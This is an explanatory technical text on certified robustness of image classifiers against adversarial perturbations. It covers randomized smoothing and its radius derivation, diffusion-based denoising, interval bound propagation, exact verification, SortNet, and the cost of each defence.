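An attack can only show that a classifier is vulnerable, whereas a proof can establish that no attack within a certain distance changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof covers every change within the attacker's budget. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under an attack.

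Randomized smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, can produce such proofs for any classifier $f$. The method makes many copies of an input $x$ and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label A that $f$ gives most often. Let $p_A$ be A's share of the copies and $p_B$ the largest share that any other label gets.

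An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance of $\|\delta\|_2$. The guarantee has to hold for the least favourable $f$ with these shares. Measure each copy's noise along the direction of the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, label A loses the most if $f$ gives it to exactly those copies that lie furthest back along this direction, because the shift moves the cloud out of that region fastest. Let $\Phi(v)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $v$. Before the shift, the region contains a share $p_A$ of the copies. Afterwards it contains

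$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For the same reason, the share of any other label can rise to at most

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Label A stays ahead as long as the first quantity is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

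Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1. Then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, label A still has at least 75% of the copies. At 0.64, both labels could have 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each one by the same amount gives an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, times that amount. The radius therefore covers such changes only up to 0.64/55.4, or about 3/255, per value. Covering the whole budget would take a radius of 1.74, and with the same noise, $f$ would have to give label A to 99.975% of the copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it lowers $p_A$ by making the copies harder to classify.

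Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so a program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get label A, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. That is the largest radius 1,000 copies can give here, and it is too small to cover 8/255. If all 100,000 copies get label A, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the radius is 1.91.

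Diffusion models help with smoothing because they can clean the noisy copies before $f$ classifies them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed the noise in a single step, then used an ordinary classifier, and reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. Their method uses nearly the same components as DiffPure, but it counts votes over many draws and calculates a guarantee from them, so incorrect gradients can't affect the result. However, the guarantee covers only small changes. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture equally, a distance of 0.5 allows each value to change by only a third of a brightness level.

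### Interval bounds and exact verification

Interval bound propagation can prove robustness without random sampling. It replaces each input value with the range it can take within the budget, then calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the current label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted perturbation can change the label.

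The ranges are often too wide. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3 and can each change by up to 0.1. The first layer computes their sum, $u$, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and their difference, $v$, which lies between 0 and 0.4. The final score is $u - v - 0.3$, and a positive score gives the correct label. The interval method treats $u$ and $v$ as independent, so it combines the lowest $u$ with the highest $v$ and gets a minimum score of −0.1, which doesn't prove that the label stays correct. But $u$ and $v$ depend on the same pixels, and $u - v$ is always twice the second pixel, so the true minimum is 0.1 and no allowed change can make the label wrong. In a deep network, this overestimate grows from layer to layer, so developers usually train the network to keep the ranges narrow.

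Exact verification removes the slack by considering cases separately. Many networks consist of units that return either their input or zero. Once a verifier assumes which one each unit returns, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to solve. With 50 undecided units there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, so verifiers use bounds to discard most of them, and they may still run out of time on large networks. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a set of test problems for verifiers, revealed some in three established ones.

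A network's design can also limit how much its output can change. In SortNet, from 2022, no output score can change by more than the largest change in any input value. If the top score leads by more than $2\epsilon$, an attacker who changes each input value by at most $\epsilon$ therefore cannot change the label, because the top score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and any other can rise by at most $\epsilon$. SortNet had a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but labelled only about 55% of clean images correctly. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues raised the certified accuracy to 41.8% by training on synthetic images. Later methods may have improved on this. The adversarially trained record holder labels far more images correctly, both clean and attacked, but nobody has proved how much of its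 robust accuracy would survive a better attack.

### What each approach promises and how long it takes

| Approach | Promise | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | None | 200 gradient steps from each of ten starts |
| DiffPure | None | 100 denoising steps |
| Majority of ten purifications | None | 1,000 denoising steps |
| Detection by attacking the input | None | A short attack |
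| Randomized smoothing | The label is fixed within an $\ell_2$ radius, at a stated confidence | Up to 100,000 noisy copies |
| Interval bounds | The label is fixed within the budget | About two more forward passes |
| Exact verification | The same, with fewer missed proofs | Anything from seconds to hours |

Defense-GAN took about 0.7 seconds to clean an image of a digit, and DiffPure increased the time to classify a CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds, both on the graphics processors of their time. Newer hardware and diffusion models with fewer steps are faster, but a defence that multiplies the computation by 190 is still hard to use on live video.

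The guarantees prove that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. They apply only to the stated norm, so they don't cover a sticker or a rotated picture. Kassis and colleagues object that certified smoothing takes thousands of samples per input and that its radius leaves out larger changes that people still wouldn't notice.

Smoothing needs many copies of an image just to return a label, although a few hundred may be enough if no radius is needed. With interval bounds, the classifier runs at its normal speed, and a developer can measure certified accuracy on test images before release. That figure doesn't establish whether a particular new image is safe, so checking one requires computing the bounds for that image too.
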